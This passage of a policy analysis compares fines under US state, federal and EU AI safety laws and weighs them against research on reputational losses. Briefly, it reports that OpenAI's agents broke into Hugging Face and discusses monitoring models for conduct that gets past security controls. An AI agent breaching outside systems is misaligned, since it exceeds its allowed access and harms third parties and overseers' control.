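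British evidence makes the contrast clearer because it covers both kinds of victim. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses cases from a period when British financial regulators announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day, which makes the reputational loss easier to measure than in American cases, where the news comes out over several years.

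| Type of misconduct | Cases examined | Main victims | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated accounts, US | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | Investors | More than 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Environmental violations, US | 478 violations, 1980–2000 | Outsiders | Too small to distinguish from zero |
| Financial misconduct, UK | Drawn from 341 cases, 2001–2011 | Customers, investors or outsiders | Nearly nine times the fine on average, but none when the victims were outsiders |

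The likely explanation is self-interest. Customers who learn that a company cheated other customers have reason to fear the same treatment, and may leave or demand a lower price. If they learn instead that it polluted a distant river, they may disapprove but can still expect to receive what they paid for.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the environmental study with more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. The newer cases are relevant because public attitudes could have changed since the original sample, which Mirova notes ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing. Average legal penalties had risen but had shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

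In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that fines should be much larger when a company harms outsiders, because its customers and investors will not punish it. By that reasoning, a law about catastrophic risk needs especially large fines. The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are small, even though both laws mainly address harm to the public.

### What else could a violation cost an AI company?

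Customers' reactions would depend on the violation. A business that gives an AI agent access to its own files has an obvious reason to care if the developer lied about losing control of similar agents. It has less reason to leave if the developer skipped a promised test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten other developers' customers just as much. The developer would probably lose no customers over a report that was four days late.

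Business customers cannot easily inspect a model, so they rely heavily on what the developer tells them. In the accounting cases, Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are expectations that nobody has written down or can easily enforce. That suggests a developer could suffer a large reputational loss if it were proven to have lied about safety. But customers might stay with a dishonest company if they had no acceptable alternative or if its model were clearly better.

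*GDPR* cites newer research on privacy fines, in which share prices fell by about 1% within three days of a fine, a loss usually much larger than the fine. The research covered only 25 announcements, and the loss may not last. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% fall would be $5 billion, or 5,000 times California's maximum penalty. But privacy violations often harm a company's own customers, and the British study found smaller reputational losses at larger companies. A penalty over one AI model might not noticeably affect the shares of Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

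In the British cases, the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine. If the same is true of AI, a $1 million penalty could do as much reputational damage as a $10 million one, because investors would react to what they learned about the company.

Investors could also sue. About 39% of the accounting cases led to a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. If a developer sold shares while hiding an alarming test result, buyers could claim they paid too much. A court finding that the developer made a false statement under SB 53 would help them, but they would still have to show that the statement mattered to investors. Their case would be much weaker if the developer had only left a section out of a transparency report.

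A listed company must tell investors about important legal risks, but a $1 million penalty is too small to be important to Alphabet or Meta on size alone. Either company might still have to disclose the facts behind the penalty if they threatened a major product or could lead to a much larger lawsuit. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, will also have to consider how any safety violation would look to future shareholders.

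A serious violation might also lead legislators to raise the fines or set minimum safety standards. A new law would apply to the violator's competitors too, so a company that released a model early would keep the extra revenue but bear only part of the burden of stricter rules.

### Does a small fine still create a real duty?

Supporters of modest penalties can argue that the amount matters less than the fact that breaking a published safety policy is now illegal. Before SB 53, a developer that did so might have faced only bad publicity, unless it had also misled customers or investors. Now its lawyers can tell managers that the law requires them to run a test the policy promises. Many companies also try to obey the law without calculating whether a violation would be profitable.

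Directors may have a personal reason to insist on compliance. Karpoff and colleagues noted in 2008 that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware could be personally liable if their companies broke the law, because violations expose shareholders to large legal penalties. That reasoning is weaker when the maximum penalty is $1 million, but the same study suggests that directors should also consider the much larger cost of a lost reputation. A board that knowingly approved an illegal release to earn an extra $9.6 million would risk more than the expected fine.

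The studies give this argument only partial support. The paper mills had a legal duty to respect their pollution limits throughout the period, yet nearly half broke them at least once. Formal orders and notices reminding the mills of that duty did not measurably improve compliance, but fines averaging $48,000 did. New York City's employers also had a legal duty, and few visibly complied. Companies seem to need some enforcement before they take a legal duty seriously.

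In the day-care study, by contrast, parents already had an obligation to arrive on time, and a small fine may have led them to treat lateness as a service they could buy. A developer might likewise see a broken promise as a business expense. To discourage this, an attorney general could publicly call the violation a breach of the law and seek a higher penalty if the company did it again, though California's maximum would still be $1 million each time.

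One successful case could therefore make every developer more likely to expect enforcement, even if the fine were small. But the state would probably have to keep bringing cases to maintain this effect. At the paper mills, a fine against one mill reduced violations at others by 64% in the first year and about 27% in the second.

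## How do other AI laws and proposals set their penalties?

Lawmakers elsewhere have faced the same problem of setting a fine that matters to very large companies. Illinois has copied New York's maximums and added a yearly audit. The European Union can fine a company a share of its worldwide revenue. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would count each day of a violation separately.

The table applies these designs to two companies, one at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold and one with $50 billion in revenue, about OpenAI's current rate. Euro amounts are converted at an assumed rate of $1.15 per euro.

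| Law or bill | Maximum for the $500 million company | Share of revenue | Maximum for the $50 billion company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, any violation | $1 million | 0.2% | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | $3 million | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 6% | $30 million | 0.06% |
| EU AI Act | $17 million | 3.5% | $1.5 billion | 3% |

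### Illinois: the same fines, with an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in early July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Latham & Watkins note that some duties, including the audit, start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bases the penalty on the violation's severity, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for a subsequent one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act creates no private right of action.

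Illinois also copied the New York wording that leaves it unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent". In the earlier example of four violations, the maximum in Illinois would be $4 million or $10 million, depending on the interpretation, as in New York. If all three states sued over the same conduct, the combined maximum would be $12 million or $24 million.

The clause lists the same four failures as California's and adds a fifth, failing to have an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the act's rules on frameworks,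 transparency reports and public statements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general.

An audit makes a hidden violation more likely to be discovered. Suppose a company skips a promised test and there is a one in five chance that anyone outside notices. As before, assume a one in three chance that the attorney general then sues, and a two in three chance that the state wins or settles after suing. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is at most about $44,000. An audit that made discovery certain would raise that limit to about $222,000.

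That could change the smaller company's decision, because avoiding a week's delay that loses 1% of the week's revenue would save it about $96,000. It would not change the larger company's decision, because the same delay would cost that company $9.6 million, more than three times the highest Illinois maximum.

The audit has weaknesses too. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The auditor only has to judge whether the company has "substantially complied". Incident reporting is in a different section of the act from the one the auditor must check, so the audit might not reveal a concealed incident. A company that expected bad findings could also skip the audit and risk a fine of at most $3 million, though the missing report would be obvious.

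In another change, Illinois requires companies to send incident reports to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency. This should help enforcement because the office that can sue does not have to wait for another agency to pass the reports on.

Other states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks.

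### Europe: a share of revenue

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, a wider group than the frontier developers in the state laws. Their duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

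The maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for companies above that. The company with $500 million in revenue is slightly below the threshold, so its maximum is €15 million, or about $17 million. For the company with $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's.

The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, so it does not have to prove its case using only what the company chooses to publish. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and that these powers apply to providers wherever they are based. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can fine a company just for ignoring a request for information or giving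 an incomplete or misleading answer. SB 53 has no such penalty.

An early fine was unlikely. The European Commission has said that its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and that these would continue after August and might intensify. If companies come to expect only discussions, the $1.5 billion maximum fine will deter them less than it should.

### What a percentage would solve

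A percentage fine would grow with the company, as the gain from breaking a rule usually does. If a week's delay loses 1% of that week's revenue, a company with annual revenue *R* gains *R*/5,200 by skipping the delay. With a fine of 3% of revenue, breaking the rule stops being profitable when the chance of paying, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 0.03*R* > *R*/5,200

The revenue cancels out, leaving *p* > 1/156, so any company would have a financial reason to wait if its chance of paying the full 3% were above about 0.6%. Under California's fixed maximum, that chance would have to be about one in ten even for the smaller company.

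Some violations would still be profitable. If a model produces a fifth of a company's revenue, withdrawing it for a month would cost the company up to 1.7% of its annual revenue. At that cost, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would deter the company from refusing to withdraw the model only if its chance of having to pay the fine were above 56%.

Like SB 1047's percentages, the maximum would also rise without a new vote, reaching $3 billion if the larger company's revenue doubled.

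### What a percentage would make harder

The most obvious dispute would be over whose revenue counts. At the annual rates estimated earlier, 3% would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $15 billion for Alphabet, even if both had skipped the same test. Much of Alphabet's revenue has little to do with frontier models. Counting only the AI laboratory's own sales would seem fairer, but a company could then lower its fine by giving its models away inside other products or putting the laboratory in a small subsidiary. Adding affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does for its threshold, would prevent that but leave open whether income from a search engine should increase a fine over an AI report.

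Revenue can also be a poor measure of what a company can afford. At the rate Anthropic was losing money in the third quarter of 2026, a $2 billion fine would nearly double its operating loss for the year.

For minor faults, the maximum would be far too high. In the earlier example, skipping a transparency report saved about $190,000, and 3% of the larger company's revenue is almost 8,000 times that. A judge would impose far less, and the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines would probably require a lower penalty. But the company would have to negotiate with prosecutors who could threaten to seek the maximum.

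Much more money would also depend on how violations are counted. If a state allowed 3% for each violation, four violations could cost the $50 billion company $6 billion, or 12% of its annual revenue. A legislature that copied the European percentage would therefore need to limit the total penalty per case.

Companies would also fight harder against a law with a maximum penalty of $1.5 billion, since business groups objected even to $1 million. If it passed, the largest developers would have far more reason to keep firm promises out of their frameworks.

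A state could address some of these objections by keeping a fixed maximum for late or incomplete documents and using a percentage only when a company knowingly created a serious danger. But the state would then have to prove what the company knew, as with the tiers in SB 53's July 2025 draft.

### Congress: a fine for every day

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. Its main penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

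That sentence would settle one of the questions that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave open. Under the reasoning in the UPS case, a transparency report that is 30 days late is probably one violation of state law, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. Under the bill, the maximum would be $30 million. The two missing reports and the unreported incident in the earlier example could bring penalties of up to $90 million if each were 30 days late.

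The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an earlier draft with the same daily rule. It suggested that the draft might be less strict than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. This would be right if state courts counted one day of the same failure as several violations, but the UPS decision makes that unlikely.

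A daily fine grows with the length of a violation but not with the size of the company. If the $50 billion company released a model a week before finishing a promised test, and the violation lasted until the test was finished, the maximum fine would be $7 million, less than the $9.6 million the company would have gained. Assuming one continuing violation and a fine that is certain to be paid, the daily fine would exceed a 1% loss of sales only for companies with annual revenue below about $36.5 billion. The daily rule would add nothing to the penalty for a false statement if the violation ended as soon as the statement was made, which might be the case.

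The bill differs from the state laws in several other ways that affect what a prosecutor could do:

- The penalty applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to face the main state fines.
- The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance as well as impose a fine.
- A loss of control would be reportable even if it hurt nobody, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify.
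- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to avoid penalties by promising little.
- The ban on false statements is narrower, because it covers only statements that a company knowingly makes in a transparency report.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The fine alone might not deter a company, because a model producing a fifth of the larger company's revenue brings in about $27 million a day, enough to pay a $10 million daily fine and have money left over. But willful violations would also be crimes, and executives might fear prosecution more than a fine that their company pays.

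### Proposals to change SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls. This would add a duty without raising the $1 million maximum penalty.

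The new duty might not carry a fine. To attach one, legislators would have to add the duty to SB 53's list of punishable failures, as Illinois did with audits, or require companies to include monitoring in their frameworks, since breaking a framework commitment is already punishable.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to pass the amendment. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models in this way if the amendment failed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The same article quotes Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, criticizing AI companies for complaining about a reckless race while fighting sensible rules. A company could monitor its own models without a law, but a legal duty would also bind its competitors, which matters if monitoring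 slows down research.

In September, OpenAI backed four other California bills. They cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Newsom has since signed the bills on assessments and auditors, and they may make qualified auditors easier to find.

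In New York, DIGIT can write regulations, but only the legislature can raise the RAISE Act's maximums.

### Could federal law replace the state penalties?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but the president cannot do so alone. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of those laws, and a challenge would succeed only if a judge found that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. SB 53 remained in force a year later.

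Congress has so far not blocked state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower, three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum judged that this ban would most affect laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The summary of their FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office names the same three laws as examples of what the bill's preemption clause targets. The clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. A state might be able to argue that the word "new" spares its existing law, but that would be hard to reconcile with the stated aim.

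Generally applicable state laws would remain, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. But if Congress had displaced SB 53, a breach of it would be harder to use as the "unlawful" practice in an Unfair Competition Law case.

A state attorney general would lose the state penalty but could opt in to enforcing the federal one. That might leave the state better off, because the federal fine accumulates daily and comes with the power to seek a court order. But the US attorney general would have priority. If the federal government sued first, a state could not sue the same company over the same violations while the case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. An administration that disliked strict enforcement could therefore use a narrow lawsuit to delay a broader one by a state.

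As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions). It would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care would cover careless conduct that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't punish if the company has kept its promises and filed its reports.
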